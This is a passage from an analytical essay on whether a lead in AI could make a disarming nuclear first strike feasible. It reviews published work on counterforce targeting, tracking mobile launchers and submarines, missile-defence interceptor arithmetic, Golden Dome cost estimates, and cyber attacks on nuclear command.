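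They also make it less useful to fire more weapons at each target. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two warheads that fail independently have a 99 per cent chance. But if half of the 10 per cent failure rate comes from having the wrong location, a second warhead aimed at the same place doesn't help in those cases, and the chance rises to only about 95 per cent. An attacker who fires two warheads at each of 200 silos should then expect ten or eleven silos to survive, instead of the two expected if failures were independent.

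The planners may also be unaware of some of the enemy's defences. Suppose they correctly calculate that, if they have understood those defences, they have a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an unknown decoy would save a quarter of the weapons, or about 50, the chance of destroying them all falls from 82 to about 74 per cent. Perfect missiles would raise that chance only to 90 per cent. By the threshold inequality, this is still too low if the attacker's losses from retaliation would be 20 times the value of the conquest.

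### Lieber and Press

"The End of MAD?" (2006), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, caused a stir by arguing that Russia could no longer count on having a second-strike capability, which mutual assured destruction (MAD) requires of both sides. Lieber and Press noted that Russia had 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had when it collapsed, and that the remaining mobile launchers and submarines rarely left their bases.

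In a model based on standard unclassified formulas, a surprise American attack in peacetime had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. That remained true if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate or only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. Yegor Gaidar, a former Russian prime minister, wrote that the analysis had an explosive effect in Moscow. Peter Flory, a senior Pentagon official, replied that it contained many errors and that the United States was not seeking a first-strike capability.

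Lieber and Press acknowledged that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and might not work. Their checks on accuracy, reliability and hardness mattered less than their assumption of surprise. If Russia had sent its submarines to sea and its launchers into the forests, the attacker would have faced a much harder problem. Leaders are most likely to consider a first strike during a crisis, when their opponent is also most likely to have dispersed its forces.

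In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) extended the argument beyond Russia. They claimed that better accuracy was making hardened silos less useful and better sensors were making it harder to hide weapons. Their policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. If the outcomes are independent, firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact in 1985 and would leave about two today.

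This is strong evidence that hardening no longer protects a silo by itself. It is weaker evidence that a strike would disarm a country, since the missiles might already have been launched. Having many launchers also still helps the defender. Aiming two warheads at each of China's roughly 475 launchers would take about 950 warheads, nearly as many as the United States has deployed on all its submarines. The Belfer Center brief concedes that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge and predicts that countries with smaller arsenals will have the most trouble protecting them.

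The claim about submarines drew the sharpest technical criticism. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) argued that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. If they are right, a China that led in AI might destroy every American silo and still face most of the warheads the United States deploys at sea.

### Wu and China's uncertain retaliation

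For decades, China had a far smaller nuclear force than the United States or the Soviet Union, so it offers a test of how much retaliation a state needs to threaten to deter an attack. In *Living with Uncertainty*, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang (2020) built a simplified model of first strikes on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Since China accepted this for so long, he concluded that its standard for effective deterrence was very low.

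In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu explains that a weaker state can deter a stronger one without guaranteeing retaliation, as long as the stronger state can't be confident of destroying its whole arsenal. He calls this first-strike uncertainty. But the uncertainty has to be large enough. The Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, which Wu takes as evidence that China's arsenal was then too small to deter them. He thinks both superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it deployed a new intermediate-range missile. Chinese leaders were not confident of that ability until the mid-1980s.

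This history supports the view that an attacker needs very high odds but doesn't prove it. The United States had no strong enough reason to attack China in 2000 or 2010, so nobody knows whether China's small force would have deterred a government that wanted to attack. Wu's latest case is also sixteen years old. China's new silos and its work on launch on warning suggest that its leaders are no longer satisfied with so much uncertainty.

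### When the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines

Submarines have not always been able to hide. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) uses declassified documents, interviews and naval histories to reconstruct American efforts to track Soviet nuclear forces. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so they had to sail past Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. Seabed microphones could hear them from hundreds of miles away. Aircraft and quieter American submarines then moved in, and some American submarines followed a Soviet one for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the submarine they were trailing.

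The Soviet Union escaped some of this pressure in the 1970s by building longer-range missiles. Its submarines could then stay in "bastions", home waters that Soviet ships and aircraft protected and where shallow seas made long-range listening harder. The US Navy responded by towing long sonar arrays closer to the bastions and trying to detect submarines as they left port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had been "very comfortable" that the United States could do serious harm to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

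The United States also tried to find Soviet mobile missiles, and in 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme for attacking them. According to a declassified history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Meeting that goal could still have left a quarter to a half of the missiles, so the aim seems to have been to limit the damage from a war rather than to escape retaliation. The programme's most ambitious project, a stealthy drone that would watch the launchers continuously, ended with the Cold War before the drone entered service.

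Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any point. The Soviet Union also had silo missiles that it could fire within minutes during a crisis, so exposing its submarines would not have disarmed it. But Long and Green's evidence shows that an important part of a superpower's deterrent can become vulnerable without outside experts noticing for years. American civilian analysts were writing that Soviet missile submarines could not be tracked at a time when the US Navy was already tracking them.

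### Pimpale's case for AI

A large lead in AI might create another such period of vulnerability. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Govind Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming strikes have been infeasible mainly because the equipment costs too much. He thinks AI could do most of the engineering and design work by the mid-2030s, cutting these costs by a factor of ten. The leading state could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would watch land and sea in any weather, other satellites would probe the water with lasers, and underwater drones would follow the submarines that the satellites found.

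In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale assumes AI short of superintelligence, which can handle most programming and routine office work but leaves experiments and some design to people. He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be easiest, because Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would then need to find only a few submarines, though it would also have to hit everything else before the victim could respond. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could be ready to attack within two to five years, and would rely on missile defence to stop whatever survived.

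The scale of this plan would make surprise difficult. A rival would see thousands of new satellites and could guess what some of them were for. It could then keep more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road, which would make the strike harder. Pimpale suggests that the attacker might disguise the satellites' purpose, but he acknowledges that espionage could expose the scheme. He also accepts that countermeasures tend to be easier to maintain than the means of attack, but argues that the state with better AI would improve its designs faster than its rival could adapt. Some countermeasures can be invented very quickly, though, as the nets over Ukrainian roads show.

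### Finding mobile launchers

A satellite camera can see the ground only in daylight and through gaps in the clouds, which over land averages about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and in bad weather, so most proposals for tracking launchers depend on it. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 study in which the US Congressional Budget Office considered 21 large radar satellites. They would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, but could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites.

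The nuclear engineer Thomas MacDonald later modelled how uncertainty about a launcher's location grows between observations. He found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on conditions, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also found that the defender had countermeasures that were cheap or already available, so he thought such satellites were unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

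The objection about cost is getting weaker, but perhaps more slowly than it seems. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each, while the Budget Office expected each additional large one to cost about $1 billion. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each small satellite covers roughly a hundredth of the area a large one would have covered. Matching 88 large satellites might therefore take 8,800 small ones, at $44–88 billion, compared with about $88 billion for the large ones. Tenfold savings of the kind Pimpale expects would weaken the objection much more than the savings so far. Even then, software would still have to pick out the launchers in the images.

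The defender can make its missiles very hard to find. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even the sharpest satellite picture could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran write that a country could also deploy hundreds of fake radio transmitters for each real one, and that AI could generate convincing traffic for them. More sensors help the attacker less if the defender has arranged everything they detect to be misleading, which is the purpose of the "fog of war machines" that Burdette and colleagues imagine.

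The record of past hunts for mobile missiles is ambiguous. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers with no confirmed kills. Long and Green consider this a poor guide to a nuclear war. The coalition had not studied the Scud force carefully beforehand, Scuds are smaller than intercontinental missiles, and pilots had little reason to take great risks against inaccurate conventional weapons. The Iraqis also passed orders by landline and courier, so American listeners had little to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear power would control its weapons that way, because communication would be slow and the crews would be isolated.

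They make a related criticism of Li Bin's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), which questioned whether American radar satellites could persistently follow China's DF-31 launchers. They point out that Li looked only at radar in space and left out drones, ground sensors and intercepted signals. AI should be good at combining such sources. A lorry that is hard to recognise in one radar image might be identifiable if software also had data on where it had been all month and which vehicles usually travelled with it. Li himself did not consider the launchers safe, given the size of the American arsenal.

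Even after an attacker finds a launcher, it can move while the attacker's missile is on its way. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Unless the attacker can redirect missiles in flight, it has to destroy the whole area the launcher could have reached. They estimate that this would take at least several dozen warheads for each launcher that could leave the road. At three dozen each, 100 dispersed launchers would require 3,600 warheads, about twice as many as the United States has deployed. The United States has avoided redirecting nuclear missiles after launch, partly for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal. Better AI might make that risk acceptable, but the attacker would need new missiles as well as new software.

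### Finding submarines

Radar can't penetrate seawater, but Pimpale cites research showing that a moving submarine can leave a surface wake that radar satellites can detect. He also says lasers of certain frequencies could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather.

Fetter and Sankaran are much less optimistic about detecting wakes. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When the radar scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine at a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots would leave no detectable waves. A missile submarine has little need to go faster, so wakes look like an unreliable way to find one that is trying to hide.

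In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) emphasises noise in the sensors' data. Making a detector more sensitive reduces the number of submarines it misses but increases the number of false alarms. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 40 million square kilometres of ocean, which a searcher divides into 100,000 squares. A detector that spots every submarine but wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand would produce ten real contacts and about a hundred false ones. Repeated searches and better software could remove many of the false contacts, but decoys designed to behave like submarines would add more.

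Stefanick writes that submarines have become quieter, so passive sonar, which only listens, seems to be detecting them at ever shorter ranges despite better signal processing. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in February 2009. Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes, can find a quiet submarine, but the pulses reveal that someone is searching.

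American missile submarines patrol alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, so they mostly stay near home in "bastions", areas protected by other forces. Stefanick argues that new sensors and underwater drones will help the defenders of these bastions before they help a distant attacker, because a country can install and maintain them more easily in its own waters. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send into the bastions, 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

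Part of this forecast depends on the United States, China and Russia improving their undersea technology at about the same pace. That would no longer hold if one side had a very large AI lead, because it might have drones that could get past the other's defences. Such a lead would have less effect on Stefanick's point about noise, because an algorithm can't recover a sound that the ocean has drowned out before it reaches a microphone. The leading state would do best to place far more microphones closer to the submarines, which is why cheap underwater drones matter more to Pimpale's case than better analysis does.

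Other forecasts disagree about how much will change. The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) judged that submarines were likely to lose the advantages that make them useful for deterrence within 30 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the main technologies in this debate, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar could improve detection, and that the gain was incremental. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. The technical evidence currently favours Sanchez and Stefanick, but neither can rule out a sensor that nobody has yet invented, which believers in superintelligence expect.

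### Could a leader know that it would work?

Even if an attacker could destroy every weapon its rival had, the attacker's leader would have to be confident of this before ordering the strike, and no country can rehearse a nuclear first strike against the real target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a president would risk the country on a machine's prediction that the strike would succeed, largely because of this problem.

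Testing the parts separately helps only to a degree. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, a state would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. The United States has test-fired the Trident II, its submarine missile, about 200 times since the 1980s. The enemy's behaviour is even harder to test. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may not practise with its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so software trained on peacetime data could fail in war. The attacker might learn from its mistakes in a long conventional war, but it would have no chance to do so in a disarming strike.

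President Kennedy faced a version of this decision in 1961. Satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had almost no working intercontinental missiles, and during the Berlin crisis he had his staff study a first strike. The study found a fair chance of substantial success, but millions of Americans could still have died if some Soviet weapons got through. Kennedy didn't attack, and the crisis ended without a war. His decision fits the argument from certainty, though he also had moral and political reasons.

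The search for weapons is easier to rehearse than the attack. A navy can track another country's submarines for years and check its results each time one returns to port. Admiral Jeremiah recalled that the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and so keep count of which were in port and which were at sea. An attacker could also practise on its own submarines, whose crews would try their best to hide. A long record of correct predictions would be real evidence that the system works, and might convince a leader who would never trust its first report.

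A much more capable AI could reduce the remaining doubt further. It could search for flaws in the plan, invent decoys the enemy might use and test the sensors against them, and notice patterns human analysts had missed. In the earlier example, this might cut the chance of an unknown countermeasure from 10 per cent to 2 or 3. But peacetime observations could not reveal a launcher that had never left its tunnel, or orders that a submarine captain would open only in wartime. To discover these, the AI would need information from spies or from breaking into the enemy's computers.

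The leader would also have to trust the AI, which might get harder as the AI became more capable, because advisers could no longer follow its reasoning well enough to check it. They could compare its conclusions with those of other AI systems, but systems built from similar data and methods might share the same mistake. The leader might not discover the mistake until the target state had launched its surviving missiles.

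The need for certainty is therefore a serious obstacle to a strike, but it doesn't guarantee safety. A leader who fears an enemy attack will accept lower odds of success, and a state might also get what it wanted without striking. Pimpale suggests that it could reveal its capabilities and hope that its rival would give in. Neither side could be sure whether a strike would succeed. Long and Green warn that a country in the rival's position would have strong reasons to scatter its weapons, raise their readiness or let local commanders decide when to fire.

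## Calculations of missile defence

A state that strikes first will probably miss some weapons, and it could use missile defence to try to stop the ones its rival fires back. In the earlier example of 200 targets, a strike that eliminated each one with 99 per cent probability had only a 13 per cent chance of leaving no weapons. Suppose that every surviving target is a missile with one warhead and that a defence stops each warhead 95 per cent of the time. The chance that none lands is then about 90 per cent. But if the strike misses a submarine with 200 warheads, the same defence would let about ten through.

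In Pimpale's plan, missile defence therefore determines how close to perfect the other parts must be. He thinks a shield against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal will probably remain implausible, but an attacker would need to stop only a weakened second strike of a few dozen missiles.

### Hitting warheads in space

A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and re-enter the atmosphere in less than a minute. The main American defence, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, attacks warheads while they coast. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which steers into the warhead's path and destroys it by collision.

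The long coast gives the defence time to shoot, but it also makes decoys very effective, because without air resistance a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A country can release many balloons that resemble warheads, or hide the warhead inside a balloon. This problem is central to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Citing earlier work by its co-chair Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the study's panel notes that a kill vehicle first detects these objects about a minute before impact, and that they appear only as points of light until the last few seconds. A nuclear explosion in space could also blind the radars that guide the kill vehicle.

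Air resistance strips away light decoys during re-entry, but only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors used that late can protect a city or a base, but not a whole country.

### How many interceptors?

The American interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, so Pimpale gives each one a 55 per cent chance of success. Four interceptors fired at the same warhead would all miss with probability 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent. That sounds reassuring, but at four shots per warhead the 44 interceptors can engage only 11 warheads. Even if the United States had the 80 interceptors it would need to fire four at each of 20 warheads, the chance that none got through would be

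(1 − 0.45⁴)²⁰ ≈ 43%.

Firing more shots at each warhead quickly raises the chance of stopping it, if each shot succeeds or fails independently. The table shows what a defence would need for a 99 per cent chance of stopping every warhead. Pimpale thinks improved interceptors could probably handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each, or 320 warheads in total.

| Warheads | Shots at each | Kill vehicles needed |
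|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 100 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 320 | 13 | 4,160 |

He imagines hundreds of interceptor missiles carrying tens of kill vehicles each. Three hundred missiles with 20 each would provide 6,000 kill vehicles, which is enough if the sensors can pick out the warheads. If ten convincing balloon decoys accompany each warhead, the defence needs about 46,000 kill vehicles to stop 320 warheads. Mistaking warheads for decoys is worse, because extra interceptors can't compensate for it. If the sensors dismiss one warhead in ten as a decoy, the chance of stopping all the warheads in an attack of 20 can't exceed 12 per cent. The American Physical Society panel says that extra shots can't overcome design flaws either, because every interceptor shares them.

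The 55 per cent figure is also very uncertain, because 20 tests are compatible with a true success rate of about 32 to 77 per cent. Over that range, the chance of stopping 20 warheads with four shots at each runs from under 1 per cent to about 94 per cent. The true rate is probably towards the lower end, because the tests were easy. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. They have never tried the system against several missiles at once.

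The panel concluded that the United States is unlikely to have a reliable defence against even North Korea's missiles within 15 years. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed when the study first came out (Breaking Defense, 2022). The Pentagon's own testing office says the system has some ability to stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. That might be enough against a stray North Korean missile, but Russian or Chinese retaliation would be harder to stop because both countries have worked for decades on defeating missile defences.

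Pimpale proposes using lasers against decoys. A laser pulse would vaporise a little of an object's surface, which would push a decoy balloon off course but barely move a warhead. This takes much less energy than destroying the warhead, and solid-state lasers have improved greatly since the 1980s. The idea is physically sound, but the United States has made little progress towards using it. The Pentagon had a related project to track and sort objects with lasers on drones, but requested no money for it in 2022.

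### Hitting missiles as they climb

Attacking a missile while its engines are burning avoids the decoy problem, because the missile hasn't released anything yet. Its flame also makes it easy to see. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* puts the time available to reach a missile at roughly 100 to 200 seconds, so an interceptor has to be close by. For launches deep inside Russia or China, that means waiting in orbit. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath them, so each interceptor spends nearly all its time too far from any given launch site to reach a missile in time.

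Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how many interceptors this would take. For a small launch area, their model comes down to roughly

*N* = *n* × 4*R*² sin *λ* / [*v*(*t* − *d*)]².

Here *n* is the number of missiles launched together, *R* is the Earth's radius, and *λ* is the highest latitude the system must cover. An interceptor with speed *v* has to wait *d* seconds while the system detects and identifies the launch, and must reach the missile before its engines stop, *t* seconds after launch. The quantity in square brackets is therefore the distance the interceptor can travel.

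Suppose that interceptors fly at 4 kilometres per second, wait 30 seconds before launching, and cover latitudes up to 43°, the northern edge of North Korea. Against a missile that burns for 190 seconds, each interceptor can reach 640 kilometres, and the system needs about 270 in orbit to have one in range. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, the reach falls to 280 kilometres and the system needs about 1,400 interceptors, five times as many. Four such missiles launched together would require more than 5,000. These figures are optimistic because the model assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly and never miss.

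The American Physical Society panel used a more cautious method to estimate how many interceptors the United States would need so that at least one would be in range of each North Korean missile. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds.

| Missiles launched together | Time allowed to decide | Interceptors for Hwasong-15 | Interceptors for Hwasong-18 |
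|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 30 seconds | 500 | 3,600 |
| 10 | None | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 5,500 | 36,000 |

An earlier study by the same society found boost-phase defence virtually impossible except in a few limited circumstances, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003). Cheaper launches have since made large constellations more realistic, but North Korea has acquired faster-burning missiles.

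A surviving submarine is especially hard to defend against because it can fire many missiles from one spot. Pimpale assumes it fires about one a minute, but in 1991 the Soviet submarine *Novomoskovsk* fired 16 in under four minutes. According to the panel, fresh interceptors take about 200 seconds to move into position, so nearly all 16 missiles would face the same group of interceptors.

Pimpale's solution is to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At the panel's figure of 3,600 interceptors per fast-burning missile, they could engage about 27 missiles at once, or about 20 if the constellation also covered the Arctic, where Russian submarines patrol. That is probably enough for one shot at each of the 16 missiles on a submarine. But if each shot had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all 16 would be only 19 per cent, and every missile that escaped could release several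 warheads.

Supporters of missile defence therefore want several layers. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that layers give the United States more than one opportunity to shoot a missile down. If three independent layers each stopped 80 per cent of the warheads that reached them, only 0.8 per cent would get through. The chance of stopping every warhead would be 85 per cent in an attack with 20 warheads and 45 per cent in an attack with 100. Layers that work in different ways should be more independent than repeated shots by identical interceptors, though not completely independent. The American Physical Society panel warns that hitting a missile during its climb could leave an intact warhead tumbling among debris, where the next layer would have more trouble finding it.

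### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build a layered national missile defence. President Trump ordered the programme, later named Golden Dome, in January 2025 and asked for interceptors in orbit. He said he expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

Trump first put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion, and the Pentagon now projects about $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting his order would cost $1.191 trillion over 20 years. More than 60 per cent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. PBS News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated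 to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) noted that the Budget Office called its version "one illustrative approach" because it had few details of the real design. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Budget Office also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system and get some missiles through.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a constellation of interceptors would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars to deploy, depending mainly on which missiles it had to stop. They deliberately assume a very low price of $1.3 million per interceptor. The satellites would last about five years at their low altitude, so the owner would also have to replace a fifth of them every year.

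General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress in April 2026 that the final design might leave out interceptors in orbit because of their cost, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). He has released few technical details, and as of early October 2026 the Pentagon had announced no successful interception from orbit, so the public evidence on homeland defence still comes mostly from the 20 tests of the older ground-based system.

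### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

Strategists often judge missile defence by its cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends on missiles. The American Physical Society panel estimated that North Korea could add a missile to a salvo for about $20 million, while the United States would have to spend about a thousand times as much on extra interceptors in orbit. The estimate uses 2012 prices, and the panel accepts that commercial rockets and mass production might cut the cost of the interceptors tenfold or more, though a tenfold cut would still leave a ratio of about 100 to one.

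Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the cost ratio between missiles and interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, building defences is a losing strategy. But if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without good AI still pays $1 million per missile, building more interceptors makes sense. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, mainly by automating the work of engineers and office staff, and says this doesn't depend on progress in robotics.

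His evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of total | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers and analysis, with some hardware and testing |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, compliance and similar office work |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Materials, parts, assembly, launches and production engineering |

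The accounts support a large saving, but not a tenfold one. If AI made all research, development and administration free, the companies would still have to pay the production costs in the last row, which are 31 to 51 per cent of the total. Total costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove roughly 70 to 80 per cent of production costs.

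Pimpale thinks AI could remove much of this cost, since part of it is also office work and suppliers' prices include engineering. His example is the star tracker, which satellites use to measure their orientation. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and qualification tests, spread over a small number of units. But making star trackers by the hundred thousand would lower that cost per unit even without AI. As a state builds more interceptors, design accounts for less of the price of each one, and materials, factory work and testing account for more.

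Ground-based interceptors show the same limit. Pimpale expects their price to fall from about $70 million to $3 million each. But each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and he doubts AI would make silos much cheaper. With one interceptor per silo, the combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of less than four. Grouping interceptors in batteries would save more.

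Pimpale assumes that each of his 100,000 interceptors in orbit would weigh about a tonne. The table compares his cost estimate with the cost at the launch price and low interceptor price that Stein and colleagues use.

| | Pimpale's forecast | Stein and colleagues' prices |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price per kilogram | $100 | About $4,200 |
| Launching 100,000 | $10 billion | $420 billion |
| Price per interceptor | $100,000 | $1.3 million |
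| Building 100,000 | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $550 billion |
| Replacing a fifth each year | $4 billion | $110 billion |

Most of the difference comes from launch prices. Pimpale expects reusable rockets such as SpaceX's Starship to lower these, so much of the saving would go to whoever had such rockets, whether or not they led in AI. His interceptor price is more doubtful. He starts from an official estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for interceptors in orbit that ended in 1993, and lowers it to account for mass production and AI. Stein and colleagues show that adding the protective satellite bodies, management and other charges brings the official estimate to about $3.4 million per interceptor in today's money. The United States never built the system, so nobody knows whether it could have met that price. By comparison, the kill vehicles in American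 ground-based interceptors cost about $60 million each.

The Budget Office's figures imply roughly $90 million for each of the 7,800 interceptors, probably including replacements. Pimpale's total works out at $200,000 each. Even at a hundredth of the Budget Office's figure, each interceptor would cost several times Pimpale's estimate.

Even if he is right that an interceptor would cost $200,000, he estimates that stopping one missile takes 10,000 of them in orbit, so the defence would pay $2 billion for every extra missile in a salvo. That is still 100 times the American Physical Society panel's estimate of a missile's cost. Comparing the price of one interceptor with the price of one missile leaves out the thousands of other interceptors that are over the wrong part of the world.

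A first strike would make this comparison more favourable to the attacker. If it destroyed 99 of every 100 launchers, a rival that wanted one more missile to survive would have to build 100, at a cost of about $2 billion. The two sides would then be spending about the same. But the attacker can destroy only the weapons it can find, and a rival could add a missile to a submarine that nobody can locate without building another 99. So cheap defences would help an attacker most against a country whose forces were already easy to destroy.

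### Building it before a rival responds

Pimpale thinks building the missile defences would take three to five years, so the low end of his two-to-five-year estimate for the whole plan looks too short. Deploying 100,000 interceptors in four years would mean building nearly 70 a day. If Starship can carry 100 tonnes, as Elon Musk has promised, getting them into orbit would take 1,000 launches, or almost five a week. Starlink, the largest satellite network today, has a little over 10,000 satellites. Once the constellation was complete, the state would have to build and launch 20,000 replacements a year to maintain its size.

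Pimpale acknowledges that production is the main technical uncertainty. AI may be able to design a cheap interceptor quickly, but factories depend on practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Testing also takes time. The United States has tested its ground-based system only 20 times in 25 years, at $200–300 million per test. A leading state could test small kill vehicles more cheaply and use better simulations, but a simulation can include only the decoys its designers know about or can imagine.

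Pimpale concedes that a constellation this large would also be impossible to hide. A rival could respond by building more missiles, but it also has cheaper options. A 1990 study by an American weapons laboratory, cited by Stein and colleagues, estimated that small ground-launched anti-satellite weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. Russia has equipped at least five of its mobile missile divisions with lasers to dazzle satellites, and American officials say it is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. A rival could also design missiles that burn faster, or launch cheap unarmed rockets to use up interceptors.

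Pimpale again expects the state with better AI to stay ahead of such measures, and notes that a first strike would destroy many of the anti-satellite weapons before the rival could use them. His argument is reasonable for the hours after a strike, but a rival could attack the first interceptors while the constellation was still too small to protect the leading state. That state would then have to decide whether to start a war before its defences were ready.

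### Delivery that avoids missile defence

A perfect defence against ballistic missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to strike coastal cities, and Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine and, in theory, unlimited range. It also has ordinary cruise missiles that fly low through the atmosphere, where interceptors designed for space can't reach them. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also mentions stealth bombers and nuclear weapons that agents smuggle into the target country in advance.

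Pimpale thinks most of these would pose little threat after a successful first strike. Few bombers would still have an airfield, and existing air defences can shoot down slow cruise missiles. He thinks sonar near major ports could detect Poseidon in time for ordinary torpedoes to stop it, and he notes that outsiders have not confirmed that Poseidon works. He takes hypersonic gliders more seriously because they manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. But they launch on ordinary rockets, so interceptors in orbit could attack them during the climb. They are also so heavy that Russia's largest missile can carry only three of them, compared with 16 normal warheads.

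These answers would reduce the danger considerably, but each depends on another defence working. Sonar has to cover every important harbour, and air defences a whole continent. Smuggled weapons are the hardest to rule out because they could already be in place before the attack. They are also a risky deterrent for their owner, which could lose control of them or provoke a war if the target discovered one. Few governments would rely on them while their missiles still worked. A government that expected its missiles to become useless might accept the risk, and an attacker could not easily tell whether it had. By the earlier inequality, if the attacker would lose 20 times as much from one smuggled bomb as it stood to gain from attacking, a 5 per cent chance that such a bomb existed would be enough to make the attack not worthwhile.

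## Tests and incidents of cyber and electromagnetic attack

If an attacker could block its rival's launch orders, it would not need to find or shoot down every weapon. It could try to do this by hacking nuclear command and control computers or by damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. It could also use either method against power grids, banks and hospitals. Austin Long (2017) makes a similar distinction between counterforce cyber targets and countervalue targets, such as factories and financial systems.

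Disrupting a society and preventing nuclear retaliation require very different levels of success. An attack that blacks out half a country for a week has done enormous damage, but an attack that stops half of a country's nuclear missiles has failed. Suppose that a first strike has a chance *s* of destroying every weapon. If some survive, an attack on command has a chance *q* of keeping them from firing until the attacker destroys them too. The chance of avoiding retaliation is then

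*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

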